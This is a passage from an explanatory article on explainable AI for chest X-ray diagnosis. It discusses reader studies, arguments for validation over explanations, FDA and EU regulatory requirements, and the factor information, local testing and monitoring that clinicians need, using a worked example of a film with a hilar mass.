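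Their other results offer little support for that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the short version in 30.6%. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases versus 75%. When the researchers compared only cases on which all versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison included fewer cases. Radiologists given a list of possible diagnoses did worst with wrong advice, following the top suggestion in 80.0% of cases when both it and its explanation were wrong.

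Expertise seems to affect how easily AI assistance misleads people. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the primary care doctors in the study. A vague factor name such as "abnormal lung" could also seem convincing, so developers should test explanations on the people who will use them.

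### Whether doctors need explanations at all

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that present methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction. A heat map shows where a model responded, but the doctor has to guess what it responded to, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked at themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating the model, inside and outside the hospital where it was developed, as a more direct way to establish that it is safe. Doctors already use many drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

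*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, takes a similar approach. Its seven questions about an AI tool cover the decision the tool would change, the patients in the study, the definition of the label, the comparison, performance on outcomes that matter, the consequences of errors, and who is accountable. None of them is about why the model made a particular prediction.

Validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the test hospitals, as chest drains probably would. A separate test on patients without drains would expose it, but somebody has to think of that test. Explanations can suggest such tests. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Its predictions could become wrong if the pattern of visits changed.

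*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* shows how an explanation can lead to a test. One method indicated that a classifier treated instruments in endoscopy images as evidence that the bowel was normal. When the researchers pasted instruments into other images, the classifier's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783. A second concept method had found no significant influence of instruments on the "normal" class, so anyone relying on that method alone would have missed the problem.

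These examples support giving explanations to the people who build and audit models, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. They provide weaker support for showing explanations to a doctor who has a few minutes to assess one patient, the situation the reader studies examine.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, objects to using a separate explanation for an opaque model. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She recommends models whose own calculations people can follow, and disputes that they are generally less accurate. CLAP and XpertXAI follow this advice in their final step.

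With images, a neural network still has to compute the factors. A doctor can check that 0.8 × "effusion" contributed most to a score, but this explains the prediction only if the factor measures effusion. The model in Nicolson and colleagues' study was also interpretable by design, and its explanations brought no significant benefit. Rudin's argument is a good reason to prefer a simple calculation to an approximate explanation of a complicated one, but it doesn't remove the need to test the factors and the people using them.

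*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* points out that a model may predict well at a new hospital while its explanations are unstable, and that an explanation may pass a technical test in a model nobody has validated elsewhere. Of the 387 ultrasound studies it reviewed, only 17 reported evaluating their explanations rather than just presenting them. If a hospital can get only one kind of evidence, validated predictions should come first, because a good explanation does not make a model reliable if it is often wrong. A developer who also shows doctors the factors is making a further claim that needs its own evidence.

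### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic imaging software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if doctors can independently review the basis of its recommendations, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), written with the Canadian and British regulators, recommends telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, when available, its logic. Draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025 also recommends reporting performance in subgroups and planning for monitoring. These recommendations are not binding, and neither document requires factor-based explanations.

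The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence and surveillance after sale, but it does not require devices to explain individual predictions. The regulation has applied since May 2021, although some devices certified under the older rules may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body, as diagnostic imaging software generally does. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must cover its ability to explain an output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much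 on a machine. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it applies to a separate list of uses, not to medical devices as such.

Under the Act as passed, the high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

So a manufacturer could meet all these rules without providing learned factors. If it does provide them, the rules contain little guidance on how to show that the factors are named correctly.

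### What to show the clinician

A doctor cannot study thousands of factors, so most of the following information belongs on a short reference page for each factor that the system displays. The screen should show only what might change the decision about the patient.

Clinicians need to know each factor's name, who or what chose it, and how well it matched radiologists' readings of new films. They should see films on which the factor is wrong as well as typical ones, because typical films alone can make a wrong name look convincing. If the factor also responds to a device or to the patient's position, the name should reflect this. For example, "drain, often with pneumothorax" is clumsier than "pneumothorax" but safer for a factor that also responds to chest drains.

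The display should also mark where the factor appears on the film. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who received only a label such as "pneumothorax" still had to reread the film to locate and describe the finding. Kayser and colleagues' results also support combining words with a heat map rather than using words alone. The doctor can then check the marked area, though marking it does not guarantee that the factor is right.

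**Error rates by finding and patient group.** An average over fourteen findings is of little use to a doctor looking at one of them. The most useful figure is the probability that the finding is present when the factor is active, which depends on how common the finding is. Suppose a consolidation factor is active on 60% of films with consolidation and 15% of those without. If 10% of films show consolidation, then consolidation is present on 0.06/(0.06 + 0.135) = 31% of the films where the factor is active. The page should also give this figure for each subgroup in which performance differs, such as patients with portable films.

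A hospital should test the factors on its own recent films before showing them to doctors. The test needs a large sample. If a factor detects 40 of 50 effusions, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. For a finding that appears on 5% of films, the hospital would need about 1,000 consecutive films to collect 50 examples. It could add positive films to estimate sensitivity faster, but it would still need a sample of consecutive films to know how common the finding is.

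Clinicians need a warning when no factor fits the image. Most systems will list their strongest factors even if the film shows something they have never learned. A system that uses a sparse autoencoder could withhold its explanation if the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is larger than on, say, 95% of ordinary local films, or if that part contributes much of the disease score. Both checks could miss a small nodule, because it may barely change the embedding, and neither would detect wrong factor names on a film that resembles the training data.

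Some evidence supports having a model pass uncertain X-rays to doctors. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model read chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Having the model read first and doctors review the X-rays it was uncertain about gave better results than either the model or the doctors alone. That study used the model's uncertainty about the diagnosis, so a warning about poorly fitting factors would need its own test.

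Hospitals should keep monitoring the factors after deployment, because their scanners, drains and patients change. A simple check is to track the percentage of films on which each factor is active every month. If an effusion factor goes from 8% of films to 15% after a new portable machine arrives, somebody should look at the films, although the cause may be a real change in the patients. Radiologists should also regularly read a random sample of films without seeing the factors, because complaints include only the errors that doctors noticed. The hospital should also record how often doctors accept wrong predictions, since even accurate factors can lead to over-reliance.

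### One film with a mass

Rafferty and colleagues show a chest X-ray with a mass at the hilum, from a patient labelled as having lung cancer. XCB, the bottleneck model that finds its own concepts in reports, correctly listed a mass but also listed consolidation, which was absent. A radiologist scored this explanation 2 out of 3, or "mostly clinically relevant". XpertXAI, which uses the radiologist's list of concepts, gave "mass" and "irregular hilum".

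A score of 2 seems fair for the text, but the error could affect the patient. Consolidation suggests pneumonia, and a doctor who accepted that finding might prescribe antibiotics and repeat the X-ray some weeks later instead of arranging a CT scan straight away. The table shows how much of the information that doctor needs is in the published evaluation of XCB.

| What the doctor needs | What the evaluation provides |
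|---|---|
| Meaning of "consolidation" and how anyone tested it | Comparison with phrases in reports, but no separate check of this concept against the image |
| Error rates by finding and group | Overall precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.854, with no breakdown by concept or patient group |
| Local performance | Concept scores from one Boston hospital, on films taken from back to front |
| Warning that no concept fits | None, as the explanation always shows the five strongest concepts |
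| Monitoring | None, as no hospital was using the model |

An overall precision of 0.598 means about four in ten of the listed concepts did not appear in the report. Some of those may have been real findings that the radiologist left out. Some concepts are surely more reliable than others, but the doctor cannot tell whether consolidation is one of the more reliable ones. The radiologist also noticed that XCB often listed spurious findings on healthy films. If the patient had come to the emergency department and had a portable film taken from front to back, even the overall figures might not apply.

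With this information, the doctor should check the film for both concepts. The mass is visible, so it justifies a CT scan whatever the model's score. The doctor should also look for the consolidation and, finding none, disregard that concept. A less experienced doctor who could not tell whether consolidation was present would need a radiologist to read the film, because the explanation does not show which concept is correct.
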